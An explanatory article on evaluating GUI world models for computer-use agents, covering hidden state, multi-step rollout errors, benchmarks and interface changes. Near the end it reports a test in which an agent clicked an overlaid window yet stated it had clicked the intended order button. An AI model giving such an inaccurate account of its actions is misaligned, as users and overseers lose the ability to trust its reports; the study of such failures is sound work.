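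The test's design explains the zeros in the first row, including for gWorld, which passed about 75% of its predictions in the single-step test. The two inputs in each pair are identical but their correct answers differ, so any model that gives one answer per input must get at least one of them wrong. Even a model that predicted both possible outcomes and picked between them at random would get both answers right in only a quarter of the pairs. The first row confirms that the researchers matched the pairs properly, but it can't be used to rank screen-only models.

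The scores for individual predictions are a little more informative, though such a model could reach at most 50%. With the screen alone, gWorld got 42% of the file predictions right, so it correctly drew one of the two possible results in 84% of the pairs. Both models scored 0% on the clipboard, which is unsurprising because nothing on the screen indicates what text was copied.

The second row is more informative because the full history contains the missing fact. Yet the history helped substantially only with the clipboard, and it made some predictions less accurate. Code2World's accuracy on files fell from 29% to 12%, and gWorld's accuracy on timers fell from about 16% to 1%.

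*The GUI Is Not the State* explains this by splitting a model's excess loss into two parts:

excess loss = δ + ε

Here δ is the information about the next screen that is in the history but missing from the model's input, and ε is the model's error in using the input it has. When the model sees only the current screen, δ is positive. When it sees the full history, δ is zero, so any remaining error is ε. Both models are designed to predict from a single screen, so a long series of earlier screens is unfamiliar input. Some kinds of state also take more work to infer from the history than others. The model only has to repeat the copied text, but it has to apply several moves in the right order for a song queue and subtract times for a timer. That would explain why the clipboard was the exception, although the experiment doesn't test this directly.

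More capable models also have trouble working out what happened from a series of screens. Pillai and colleagues gave models from eight families three screenshots from a desktop recording and asked them to put the screenshots in chronological order. The best model got 65.1% right, compared with at most 17% for guessing.

### Recovering the state from the history

The third row of the table comes from adding an estimator, a separate model that only works out the hidden state. The researchers made it by training Qwen3.5-2B, a small model that accepts images and text, on 2,538 recorded histories. The estimator receives the earlier screens and actions and an instruction that specifies which kind of state to report, but not the action whose result the world model has to predict. For a file, it reports whether the file exists at its original location and whether it exists at the destination.

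The researchers left the world models unchanged and trained four estimators, one for each kind of state. They then trained a single estimator to reproduce both the correct answers and the probabilities the four had given. This single estimator recovered the exact state for 88.6% of the histories.

Much of the improvement comes from a set of hand-written rules between the estimator and the world model. Suppose the estimator reports that a timer has 300 seconds left, and the action is to wait 360 seconds and open the notifications. The rules determine that the timer will have rung, and the request sent to the world model specifies a notification card with the lines "Clock", "Time's up" and "Stop". The world model has little left to predict because the request already contains the outcome.

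To measure what the rules add, the researchers kept the recovered states fixed and added to the request in stages. They did this only for files and timers. These runs used the separate estimators, so the last row differs slightly from the earlier table. The scores are again the share of pairs with both predictions correct.

| Request contains | Files, Code2World | Files, gWorld | Timers, Code2World | Timers, gWorld |
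|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered state | 1% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| State and its consequence | 4% | 14.5% | 0% | 0% |
| State, consequence and description of the screen | 26% | 40.5% | 0.5% | 22.5% |
| Full request, rewritten for each model | 78.5% | 85.5% | 84% | 88.5% |

With only the recovered state, the models did no better than with the raw history. Even when the request stated the outcome, such as that the timer had rung, the models got no timer pairs right. The full request changes several things at once, so the experiment doesn't show which change matters most. Layout explains only a small part of the gain for timers, because 311 of the 319 timer predictions that Code2World newly got right with the full request had previously shown the wrong timer outcome.

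The true state passes through the same rules, so the 84 to 100% in the first table shows only that these models can usually draw the right screen when a detailed request specifies it, not that they understand what a hidden clipboard or timer does. To use this method, someone therefore has to write down in advance how each kind of state affects each action, which is feasible for a timer but much harder for, say, the approval rules in a company's expense software.

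The estimator's mistakes also lead to mistakes by Code2World. In a comparison of two versions of the estimator, Code2World got 91.6% of pairs right when both versions had recovered the states correctly, and none when both had failed. The single estimator was also somewhat less accurate in apps it had not trained on, at 79.8% overall and 72% for timers, compared with 85.3% on long histories in apps it had trained on.

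The estimator also reports only one value and cannot represent uncertainty, unlike the belief state of Kaelbling and colleagues. The world model therefore receives a definite answer even when it is unclear whether a move went through. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a world model keep probabilities for the current state and let the agent query them. An agent that learns the file might be in either of two folders could then look before acting. Kumar and colleagues found that access to such beliefs helped language-model agents in text games, for instance when searching a simulated house for an object. They wrote the beliefs by hand for each game, so it is still unknown whether a model can learn accurate ones for real software.

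No estimator can recover an event that left no trace in the history. Pillai and colleagues point out that most agents receive occasional screenshots, not a video, so things can happen between them. Someone might also move a shared file from another computer. An agent with access to the files and application data can read them directly instead of guessing, as in *StateAct*. In the spreadsheet example, it would read the cell's contents to find out whether the total is a formula.

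### Does it help an agent complete tasks?

The researchers also tested whether recovered state helps in live use, on AndroidWorld's 116 phone tasks. The agent used Code2World to look ahead at three candidate actions at a time. In the last condition, only Code2World received the recovered state, so it could affect the agent's choice only through the predicted screens.

| Agent | No world model | With Code2World | With Code2World and recovered state |
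|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65 tasks | 68 tasks | 70 tasks |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 48 tasks | 52 tasks | 55 tasks |

*The GUI Is Not the State* reports these results as relative gains of 66.4% for GPT-5.4 and 74.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Each figure is the number of tasks gained from recovered state as a percentage of the number gained from adding the world model. GPT-5.4 gained two tasks against three, and Qwen3-VL-8B gained three against four, so one more or one fewer success would change the percentages substantially.

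For Qwen3-VL-8B, the paper also compares the last two conditions task by task. The agent completed 52 tasks in both and failed 61 in both. It gained three with recovered state and lost none. If recovered state made no difference, each of those three changes would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, and the probability that all three go the same way is

2 × (½)³ = 0.25

This is the exact two-sided p-value, and it is far above the usual threshold of 0.05. Six gains and no losses would bring it below that. For GPT-5.4 the paper reports only the totals, so the net gain of two could be two gains and no losses or ten gains and eight losses.

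The three gained tasks fit the explanation, since the agent had to delete a file, move a file and save a copy of a receipt. But the one the researchers describe in detail, deleting a file called q2a8_fancy_banana.mp3, is less clear. Without recovered state, Code2World predicted a screen showing a file with a similar name, and the agent kept scrolling until it ran out of steps. With recovered state, the prediction no longer contained the wrong file, and the agent searched for the right one. The estimator had added only that the file still existed in its original place, which was true from the start, so the more precise request may have helped as much as any memory of earlier steps. A tester could check this by giving Code2World the name of the file without its state.

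### How common is aliasing?

Nobody knows how often aliasing affects agents in ordinary use. StateAliasBench doesn't measure this, because its builders designed every pair to contain aliasing. AndroidWorld gives a rough indication. Recovering four kinds of state changed the outcome of three of its 116 tasks for one agent. That could be an underestimate, because the agent may have failed other tasks for unrelated reasons or because they depended on another kind of state. For example, where a phone's back button leads depends on the screens the user visited before, which is not one of the four kinds.

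A benchmark in *Interactive Reward Agent* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that hidden state often matters on desktops. It uses 321 recorded attempts at desktop tasks to test how well automatic graders can tell whether an agent succeeded. The screen is usually enough to judge only 40 of them. Another 192 require checking the contents of a file, and 89 depend on settings or other hidden state. However, Shi and colleagues designed the collection to emphasise such cases. The benchmark also covers only whether a finished task is correct, and a setting can affect that without changing what the next click does.

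To estimate directly how often hidden state matters, a tester would need logs from real use in which the same screen and action occur many times, and would count how often the next screen differs. Exact repeats are rare, and a different next screen may only reflect a new advertisement or a slow connection. The tester would also need to know which differences change the best action. Hidden state may be a larger problem when an agent predicts several steps ahead, because a fact can disappear from the screen partway through. *GUI-CC* (2026) includes a Code2World rollout that reaches the right final screen with its history but loses track of the task without it.

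## Testing predictions over many steps

A world model can do well on single steps and still be unreliable when an agent looks several steps ahead. In the usual test, each prediction starts from a real screen, so a mistake on one step doesn't affect the next. In a rollout, only the first screen is real. If the model wrongly predicts that a search found a restaurant, it then has to predict what happens when the agent taps a result that doesn't exist.

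A rollout of three steps applies the model M to its own output twice:

ŝₜ₊₃ = M(M(M(sₜ, aₜ), aₜ₊₁), aₜ₊₂)

Errors can grow with each step of such a chain, which *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (2022) calls compounding error.

### From one step to seven

Suppose a model is right on 90% of steps and its errors are independent. The probability that seven steps in a row are all right is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same assumption to calculate how many steps H it takes for the success rate to fall to s, when each step succeeds with probability p:

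H ≈ ln(s) / ln(p)

The success rate drops below half at the seventh step when the one-step accuracy p is 0.9, and at the 69th when p is 0.99. Raising one-step accuracy by nine points therefore makes the usable rollout about ten times as long.

The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant, that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one. For software, these assumptions can be too optimistic or too pessimistic.

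They are too optimistic if one error makes the next more likely. A model that learned from real screens may be less accurate on its own output, where text may be missing or buttons misplaced. The software can also amplify an error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains this with a number L, which limits how much one step can multiply an existing error. If each prediction also adds a new error of at most ε, the total after H steps is at most

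ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᴴ⁻¹) = ε(Lᴴ − 1) / (L − 1)

With L = 2, the limit after seven steps is 127ε, while with L = ½ it stays below 2ε for a rollout of any length. L varies within an interface. Opening a file from a list can amplify an error, since one wrong name leads to a different document. Pressing the home button usually reduces the error, because a phone returns to the same home screen from almost any app.

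A language model can also become less accurate when its input contains its own earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as the words came up one at a time. They then replaced some of the models' earlier answers with wrong ones. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models had the same problem, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not. The task did not involve interfaces, but a world model that receives its own predictions as history also has its earlier mistakes in its input.

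The assumptions are too pessimistic if errors cluster. A model that predicts every step correctly in nine apps and every step incorrectly in a tenth has an average one-step accuracy of 90% across the ten apps, and 90% of its seven-step rollouts are also perfect. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) makes a related argument about text generation, where only about 9% of tokens may depend on distant context and carry most of the risk. A rollout can also recover from an error, for instance when the agent returns to the home screen, or contain an error that never affects the task. A tester therefore has to run the rollout to measure its reliability and can't calculate it from a one-step score.

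### How GUI-CC tests rollouts

*GUI-CC* does this for world models of phones. It has 500 recorded tasks and 200 agent tasks.

The recorded tasks come from GUIOdyssey, a public dataset of phone tasks, many of which involve several apps. The world model receives only the first real screenshot and then the recorded actions, one at a time. The remaining real screenshots are used only for scoring. The researchers favoured recordings in which many steps depend on earlier ones, so these tasks are probably harder to simulate than ordinary phone use.

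In the agent tasks, which cover 30 apps, GPT-5.5 chooses each action by looking at the predicted screens, as if it were operating a phone. People first carried out each task in an Android emulator and wrote down milestones the agent should reach in order. The agent usually gets about twice as many steps as a person needed.

A rollout is contextually consistent if a phone could show all of the rollout's screens in that order. Each screen can look fine on its own even when the sequence is impossible, for example when a saved note disappears although nobody deleted it.

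Some of the metrics are familiar from single-step tests, such as element alignment and action adherence. GUI-CC adds five, with GPT-5.5 as the grader:

- *Usability* measures whether a predicted screen is readable and complete enough to operate.
- *State persistence* measures whether searches, selections and saved items carry over to later screens.
- *Rollout dynamics* measures whether changes follow the actions promptly and in the right order.
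- *Action progress*, for recorded tasks, is the share of recorded actions that the rollout supports before its first failure.
- *Milestone progress*, for agent tasks, is the share of milestones that the agent reaches before the first one it misses.

A rollout supports a recorded action if the predicted screen allows the action, the next screen shows its effect, and the following recorded action is then possible. After the last action, the task must be complete. A rollout that supports the first two of 12 actions and fails on the third scores 16.7%, even if some later screens are right.

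### Results with and without history

The researchers tested 12 world models. Six of them, which write code, were tested both with and without a history of up to three previous screens and actions. The table shows some of the results, all out of 100.

| World model | History | Usability, recorded | State persistence, recorded | Action progress | Milestone progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | no | 98.2 | 35.9 | 14.7 | 51.2 |
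| GPT-5.5 | yes | 99.4 | 59.5 | 15.3 | 70.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | no | 99.6 | 46.9 | 13.1 | 41.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | yes | 99.6 | 65.0 | 16.4 | 48.1 |
| Code2World | no | 95.8 | 21.7 | 9.1 | 19.4 |
| Code2World | yes | 96.0 | 38.0 | 9.5 | 32.2 |
| gWorld, 32 billion parameters | no | 91.9 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 15.4 |
| gWorld, 32 billion parameters | yes | 95.0 | 8.3 | 3.6 | 24.4 |
| GPT Image 2 | no | 99.9 | 60.4 | 16.7 | 43.9 |
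| Flux.2-dev | no | 94.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

GPT Image 2, OpenAI's image generator, had the highest action progress, supporting an average of 16.7% of the recorded actions before its first failure. Scores are low partly because the metric stops counting at the first failure. If every recording had 12 actions, a model with independent errors and 90% accuracy would average about 54%, and one with 67% accuracy would average about 17%. The result therefore doesn't prove that early errors make later ones more likely.

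Flux.2-dev, another image generator, scored 94.1 for usability on the recorded tasks but zero for action progress, so a high usability score is weak evidence of a good rollout. The grader receives only the predicted screen when it scores usability, so a clean picture of the wrong app can get full marks, and so could an unchanged copy of the first screenshot. Flux.2-dev may well have produced near-copies, because the grader could identify the type of action from its predictions only 4.1% of the time.

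History made rollouts more consistent without making them much more useful on recorded tasks. For Code2World, it raised state persistence from 21.7 to 38.0 and rollout dynamics from 31.1 to 58.9, but action progress rose by only 0.4 points. The researchers found that many rollouts with high consistency scores had selected the wrong item or kept an old search term, mistakes that a rollout can carry forward consistently. For the code model that Xu and colleagues trained, history lowered action progress from 9.3 to 8.0.

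History helped more in most of the agent tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 70.9 for milestones with history and 51.2 without it. These scores are much higher than those for action progress, but the two measures are not comparable. An agent can adapt to whatever the predicted screen contains, while a recorded action may refer to a button missing from that screen. Milestones are also further apart than single actions.

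The agent results probably come from fewer tasks than the benchmark contains. State persistence and rollout dynamics scores are each averages of five yes-or-no questions per task. With 200 tasks, each score would average 1,000 answers and could take any value to one decimal place. But all 36 published scores on these two metrics match a whole number of answers out of 120, the total for 24 tasks. If only 24 tasks were used, each task counts for about four points, and small differences between models mean little.

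The specialised models do far worse over many steps than in single-step tests. Xu and colleagues measured Code2World's action adherence at 94.3 on single steps, compared with 35.4 in GUI-CC's recorded tasks without history. Compounding error can't explain the whole gap, because the screens and graders also differ. To isolate the effect of compounding error, a tester could run the same recordings twice, once with the real screen as input at every step and once with the model's own predictions. *GUI-GenBench* (2026), which tested 12 image generators on 700 samples, also found that models with good single-step results did not consistently produce coherent sequences.

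### How the rollouts fail

GUI-CC illustrates four typical failures. Suppose a user asks an agent to save a restaurant in a maps app and then send its address to a friend in a messaging app.

In the first kind of failure, the rollout moves to another app. The agent taps "Share", and the model predicts a compose window in an email program. Each later screen may follow reasonably from the one before, but the rollout no longer includes the message to the friend.

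A predicted effect can also appear late. The agent taps the star to save the restaurant, and nothing changes on the predicted screen. The star turns yellow two steps later, while the agent is only scrolling. An agent that plans with this rollout might tap the star again and, on a real phone, remove the restaurant from the list.

Sometimes the model shows the right effect and then loses it. For example, the star turns yellow at once, but the restaurant is missing when the agent opens the list of saved places. Finally, the model may draw a new home screen each time the agent returns to it. If the messaging app was in the bottom row at the start and other icons have replaced it, the agent can't open the app.

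To find out what causes such failures, the researchers took a random sample of 200 failed rollouts from GPT-5.5 and GPT Image 2 and assigned each a main cause:

- In about 42%, the model lacked knowledge of the software, such as what appears after a tap on an app's icon or how a save button behaves.
- In about 33%, errors accumulated. A small early mistake led to repeated searches, frozen screens or the wrong page.
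- In about 25%, the rollout contradicted itself, for example by forgetting typed text or a selected item.

A single-step test can in principle detect the missing knowledge, since a model that doesn't know what a button does will mispredict its effect even when given a real screen. It would miss most of the other 58% of failures. The causes overlap, but the annotators had to choose one. A gap in the model's knowledge may produce the first mistake, which later predictions make worse, so better knowledge of apps might prevent more than 42% of the failures. The sample comes from two general-purpose models, and specialised ones such as gWorld may fail in other ways.

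### What the scores can miss

In GUI-CC, GPT-5.5 helped to select the recorded tasks, operates the simulated phone in the agent tasks, grades the results and is itself one of the world models. It may operate its own screens more successfully or give them higher grades. The recorded tasks show no obvious sign of this bias, since both GPT Image 2 and Claude Opus 4.7 with history made more progress than GPT-5.5. The agent tasks, where GPT-5.5 leads by more than 20 points, need to be repeated with another agent and another grader.

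The researchers also found that the grader was too lenient when a rollout looked smooth but contained a small error that mattered, such as the wrong item or an outdated search. A tester could check for this by asking the grader about specific facts, such as which contact the agent has selected, and comparing its answers with a person's.

Comparing a predicted screen with a single real one can be too strict. If the agent searches for Italian restaurants, the model has no access to the app's actual listings, so it generates plausible names. Element alignment will be low because the text differs from the recording, even if every button works correctly. The best element alignment score on the recorded tasks was only 17.8, and it is unclear how much of the shortfall reflects real faults. Action progress is less strict because the grader accepts an equivalent button or result. But the rollout may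 still fail if the next recorded action is to open a particular restaurant that isn't in the generated list.

Milestone progress has the opposite weakness, because the agent only has to reach the milestone on a predicted screen. A model that shows "Saved" after every tap would help the agent reach its milestones, even if the same taps might do nothing on a real phone. A high score shows that the simulated phone stays usable, but the agent's plan could still fail in the real app. Each task has a saved emulator snapshot, so a tester could replay the agent's actions there to see whether they work.

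### Replaying the agent's actions in the real environment

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this kind of replay in four text environments: ALFWorld (a simulated household), SciWorld (a set of science experiments), TextWorld (a text adventure) and WebShop (a simplified online shop). They trained two small language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to predict each environment's next response from the full history. The training data were 40,000 recordings by GPT-4o for each environment, or 70,000 for WebShop.

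An agent then attempted tasks inside the world model, with no access to the real environment. Afterwards the researchers replayed its actions in the real environment and counted how often they completed the task. The consistency ratio compares that with the agent's normal success rate:

consistency ratio = success rate after replay / success rate in the real environment

The table gives the results for the Qwen world model, averaged over seven agents. One-step accuracy is the share of predictions that matched the real response exactly.

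| Environment | One-step accuracy | Success in real environment | Success after replay | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 99.9% | 61.5% | 59.2% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 98.6% | 45.4% | 41.1% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 70.6% | 99.5% | 91.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 79.1% | 30.2% | 20.1% | 0.67 |

In ALFWorld, one-step accuracy is so high that even the simple formula predicts good rollouts. With the unrounded accuracy of 99.87% per step, it gives about a 94% chance that 50 steps in a row are all right.

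More surprisingly, the model is more accurate on single steps in WebShop than in TextWorld, but its rollouts are much better in TextWorld. This is probably mainly because exact matching counts a correct prediction as an error if its wording differs. "You are carrying a key" and "You have a key" describe the same situation, and the next prediction can start from either. In WebShop, a wrong prediction may contain products that the shop doesn't sell, and the agent may spend the rest of the rollout trying to buy one.

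The consistency ratio compares two overall success rates, so tasks that the agent completes only after planning in the world model can hide tasks that it no longer completes. The ratio can exceed 1, as it did for GPT-4.1 in SciWorld. It also measures only whether the actions work, so a rollout with wrong details can still count as a success.

The ratio also depends on the agent. In SciWorld it was 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.90 for GPT-4o, whose recordings had trained the world model. Weaker agents take more actions that GPT-4o would not, so the model has to predict results that are rare in its training data. In a smaller experiment, the researchers kept the number of SciWorld recordings at 4,000 but took them from four agents. The ratio rose from 0.49 to 0.81 for GPT-4o-mini, which was not one of the four, but fell from 0.87 to 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was. A tester should therefore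 run rollouts with the agent that will use the model, so that the test includes the mistakes that agent tends to make.

### WebWorld and long histories

In *WebWorld*, Xiao, Tu and colleagues (2026) trained a world model for the open web on about 1.06 million examples, including recordings from many real websites. They say it can simulate more than 30 steps. On the long-horizon part of their benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter version scored 77.0 out of 100, compared with 82.9 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 69.2 for GPT-4o.

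These scores appear to measure how well the model predicts the next page from a long, correct history, rather than how accurate its rollouts are. The test uses recordings of more than ten steps and gives the model the full history before it predicts the next page. If that history is the recorded one, the model's own errors never enter its input. Predicting well from a correct history is necessary for a good rollout, but it is much easier.

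The score also includes partial credit, so 77 doesn't mean that 77% of predictions were right. GPT-4o, the grader, gives 1.0 if the action's main effect is clearly present, 0.7 if it is mostly there, and 0.4 if the model changed the right kind of element in largely the wrong way. A model that always made the last kind of mistake would score 40. In a separate test on the same long recordings, GPT-4o chose which of two pages came from a real browser. It picked WebWorld's page 37% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the pages were indistinguishable.

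Xiao and colleagues report that WebWorld tends to predict overly optimistic outcomes that suit the agent's action. Its training data may contribute to this. The researchers removed steps after which nothing visibly changed, and for one group of recordings they kept only successful attempts, so the training data had few examples of clicks that do nothing or tasks that fail.

Optimistic prediction errors are particularly harmful when an agent compares many rollouts, because rollouts with these errors seem to reach the goal fastest and the agent may prefer them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls this model exploitation and notes that it gets worse the more an agent plans with a flawed model.

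### Which software allows long rollouts

Rollouts stay accurate longest when fixed rules determine what happens next and the model has the facts to apply them. ALFWorld and SciWorld meet both conditions, partly because the researchers gave the world models a full description of the starting state. In ALFWorld, this includes the contents of closed cupboards, which the agent can't see, so the model has little hidden state to guess. TextWorld's model received no such description and still had a ratio of 0.92, although its tasks were easy enough for most agents to complete nearly all of them.

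Environments with fixed rules also take less data and a smaller model to learn. In the three text games, one-step accuracy improved little after about 20,000 recordings, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned most of the rules. In WebShop, accuracy kept rising up to about 70,000 recordings, and larger models did better.

The survey by Li and colleagues recommends predicting the complete next state when it is compact, as in a text game. The full code of a web page is much longer, so a model has more opportunities to drop or change something at every step.

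By analogy, a calculator, a settings menu or a form with a fixed sequence of pages should allow longer rollouts than a search engine, an inbox or a news feed. No published result here tests this directly, and GUI-CC suggests that current phone models also mispredict the predictable parts, such as what a save button does. More training might fix those errors, but it can't enable a model to predict which emails will arrive tomorrow.

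When content is unpredictable, the agent can get the real data and continue the rollout from there. In *From Word to World*, GPT-4o's consistency ratio on WebShop rose from 56% to nearly 100% when rollouts started with real search results. This is often practical because a search is usually harmless. An agent could search the real site and use its world model only for the later steps, such as adding a product to the basket and placing the order.

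## Testing on changed and unfamiliar interfaces

The tests so far use recorded versions of software, so a world model can pass them and still fail later. Developers may update the software, or a user may send the agent to an app or website that wasn't in the training data. The screen may also change in the few seconds between the agent's screenshot and its click.

### When the software is updated

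Researchers can use older website designs to test how an agent handles design changes, since future designs aren't available yet. *TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) uses an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each with six designs. The first five run from the early web to the present, and the sixth is mostly a plain, minimal one. The content and tasks stay the same across designs, but the layout, the underlying code and the steps needed to complete a task differ. For example, one old design has its search box at the bottom of the page, and a modern one interrupts the agent with pop-up advertisements.

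Agents that worked from images had the most trouble. Given screenshots with a numbered mark on each element, Qwen3-VL 8B completed 2.6% of the tasks on the oldest design and 21.4% on the design it handled best. Given HTML, it completed between 20.4% and 27.8%, depending on the design. Ishmam and Marino suggest that a redesign changes a site's appearance more than its code. People completed about 97% of the tasks.

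Text-based agents became less robust after training on a single design. The table shows the share of tasks that Qwen3 4B completed from the accessibility tree.

| Training | Oldest design | Present-day design | Minimal design |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 18.8% | 23.0% |
| Oldest design only | 23.0% | 9.7% | 12.9% |
| Present-day design only | 13.6% | 20.1% | 17.8% |
| First five designs | 31.7% | 31.0% | 29.7% |

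Each design has 103 test tasks, so the one-point gain from training on the oldest design is about one task. The same training roughly halved the agent's success on the present-day design.

Training on five designs also helped on the sixth, which the agent had never seen. Part of that gain may come from having about five times as many recordings. But the version of Qwen3 4B that reasons before answering did slightly worse on the minimal design, scoring 27.9% after this training and 29.5% without it.

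To collect recordings for every design, Ishmam and Marino had people refine a general plan for each task on one design, then had a stronger agent carry it out on all six. A plan such as "find the article, then check its date" still works after a redesign, even though the redesign often breaks recorded clicks. Qwen3 4B did not improve when it learned only the actions from all six designs, averaging 18.5% compared with 20.4% without training. When it also learned the stronger agent's written reasoning, plans and notes, it reached 37.7%.

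None of these agents used an explicit world model, so *TimeWarp* measures their built-in expectations. A tester could use the same sites to test predictions by performing one action, such as a search, on every design and comparing each predicted page with the real one.

### Holding out whole apps

To measure how a world model handles unfamiliar software, a tester has to keep some software entirely out of its training data. Setting aside random screens isn't enough. If the data contain 1,000 steps in a calendar app and the tester removes 100 at random, nearly every test screen will closely resemble one the model trained on, so the model can score well by memorizing that app.

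Holding out whole recordings is better, but it only tests new tasks in a familiar app. Holding out the calendar app entirely tests whether the model can handle a new layout. Holding out every app for organising work, including calendars, to-do lists and notes, tests whether it can handle a new kind of software.

In such a test, the number of apps matters more than the number of screens. If n transitions come from several apps, with m from each, they are worth about as much as

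n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones, where ρ measures how similar the results are within an app, from 0 to 1. With 500 transitions from ten apps and a ρ of 0.1, that is only about 85.

Two of the six parts of MWMBench, the phone benchmark by Koh and colleagues, come from sources held out of training entirely. These are AndroidWorld and the Korean apps, which have no public training data. The other four parts contain random steps from datasets that gWorld trained on. The table compares instruction accuracy before and after training.

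| Model | Average of four training sources | AndroidWorld | Korean apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B, before training | 28.6% | 30.8% | 30.1% |
| gWorld, 8 billion parameters | 76.8% | 75.0% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B, before training | 52.2% | 53.4% | 52.5% |
| gWorld, 32 billion parameters | 80.6% | 79.9% | 75.7% |

Most of the improvement carried over to the new sources. The smaller model gained 48 points on the familiar sources, 44 on AndroidWorld and 37 on the Korean apps. Some of this gain comes from learning to write code that renders, which takes no knowledge of any particular app. Among predictions that rendered, the gains were about 29, 23 and 19 points, so a smaller share of the improvement carried over than in the overall scores.

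However, a new source doesn't guarantee new apps, since a common app could appear in both the training recordings and AndroidWorld. The Korean set changes the language as well as the apps. The hidden-state estimator described earlier had a stricter test, on apps it had not trained on, and was somewhat less accurate there.

Predicting screens well in unfamiliar apps may not help an agent choose better actions. *Code2World* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model trained on recordings from one dataset, AndroidControl, raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's success on AndroidWorld by 9.5%. But in a test on unseen apps, *Beyond Next-Screen Prediction* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that ranking actions by their predicted screens did worse than following the confidence of the model that proposed them.

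### Retrieving current documentation

Retraining a world model after every software update is slow. The main alternative is to leave the model unchanged and give it the software's documentation when it makes a prediction. *R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) does this with about 30,000 passages from official manuals and wikiHow guides.

At the start of a task, a language model rewrites the user's request as a clear question. For example, "Fork ChatGPT" becomes a question about copying the ChatGPT repository in GitLab. The system finds passages similar in meaning to the question, and a language model reorders them by relevance. The world model uses the top five to predict several steps ahead for each candidate action. The judge, which also receives the passages, then ranks the candidates against each other.

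Mei and colleagues compared R-WoM with an agent with no world model, an agent given only the documentation, and WebDreamer. The table shows the share of tasks each completed, averaged over three runs.

| Agent | Benchmark | No world model | Documentation only | WebDreamer | R-WoM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | OSWorld | 26.4% | 30.8% | 28.4% | 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | WebArena | 21.8% | 22.4% | 24.5% | 28.5% |
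| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | OSWorld | 22.4% | 22.2% | 23.5% | 26.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | WebArena | 27.7% | 30.7% | 29.8% | 33.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | OSWorld | 28.5% | 27.8% | 31.2% | 38.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | WebArena | 28.9% | 32.8% | 31.9% | 34.6% |

Mei and colleagues report relative gains of 5.6% to 23.4% over the next-best method, or 1.8 to 7.3 percentage points. These results cover only tasks that have a tutorial, about a quarter of OSWorld and just over a third of WebArena. For OSWorld tasks without one, the researchers generated tutorials from recordings of other tasks, and the gain over the next-best method was 2 to 3 points.

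R-WoM differs from WebDreamer in using rankings instead of grades, as well as in using documentation. When Mei and colleagues replaced the rankings with WebDreamer-style grades, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on OSWorld fell from 39.1% to 36.5%. The ranking therefore seems to account for about a third of R-WoM's lead over WebDreamer on OSWorld.

The researchers also varied the length of the rollouts from one step to four. WebDreamer's success levelled off early and declined beyond two steps, while R-WoM's peaked at about three and then declined too. A manual delays the decline because it lists steps in order, which gives later predictions something to follow besides the model's own earlier output.

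Both benchmarks use fixed versions of the software, so it is less clear whether R-WoM can correct knowledge that an update has made outdated. The documentation could even be newer than the software, because R-WoM draws on GitLab's online manual while WebArena uses a frozen copy of the site. A tester could run an old and a new version of an app, each with the old and the new manual. If documentation corrects outdated knowledge, the agent should do best when the manual matches the app's version.

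A manual can't cover undocumented behaviour, such as a redesign that a company is testing on some users, or show the current state of the screen, such as a dialog that has just opened. It may also be too general for the task. For example, when a user asked for employees' ages based on their birthdays, R-WoM retrieved a passage about date formats. Most of R-WoM's failures were in content-editing tasks, where the agent has to work out intermediate steps and select or drag things precisely.

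### The gap between looking and clicking

Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured how long an agent takes to act on a screenshot. Claude Opus 4.6 took an average of 6.51 seconds on ten OSWorld tasks, with a range from 3.18 to 13.23. Because the sample is small, the true average could plausibly be anywhere between about 4 and 9 seconds, and it will differ for other models.

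Suppose an agent is filling in an expense claim and decides to click "Save draft", in the middle of the screen.

1. At 0 seconds, the agent takes a screenshot. "Save draft" is at position (960, 620).
2. At 2 seconds, the operating system opens an update dialog. Its "Restart now" button covers the same position.
3. At 6.5 seconds, the click arrives at (960, 620), and the computer restarts.

The world model may have predicted correctly that "Save draft" saves the claim, but the click never reached that button. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, express the problem as a condition:

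s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)

Here s_c is the state when the agent takes the screenshot, s_u is the state when the action arrives, and Bind(a, s) is the element or value that action a refers to in state s. If the click had landed on an empty part of the dialog, it would probably have done nothing. If the agent had pressed Enter instead, it might have activated the dialog's default button.

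A page can change before the agent acts, even without an attacker. Jiang and colleagues give the example of the Forbes homepage, where an advertisement loads late and covers part of the page the agent is about to click. The layout may also stay the same while the price next to a "Buy" button goes up or a one-time code expires before the agent submits it.

Xu tested what happens when a window opens one second after an agent takes a screenshot. Claude Opus 4.6 clicked a full-screen window in 30 of 45 trials. It never clicked a dialog in the centre of the screen, usually reporting instead that it couldn't continue. It may have taken a second screenshot, since the first wouldn't have shown the dialog. When the window was placed exactly over an order button, the agent clicked the window in all 45 trials and reported that it had clicked the button. Qwen3.6-plus missed the same window every time,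 but only because it aimed slightly lower. Xu placed these windows deliberately, so the results don't show how often clicks land on the wrong target in ordinary use.

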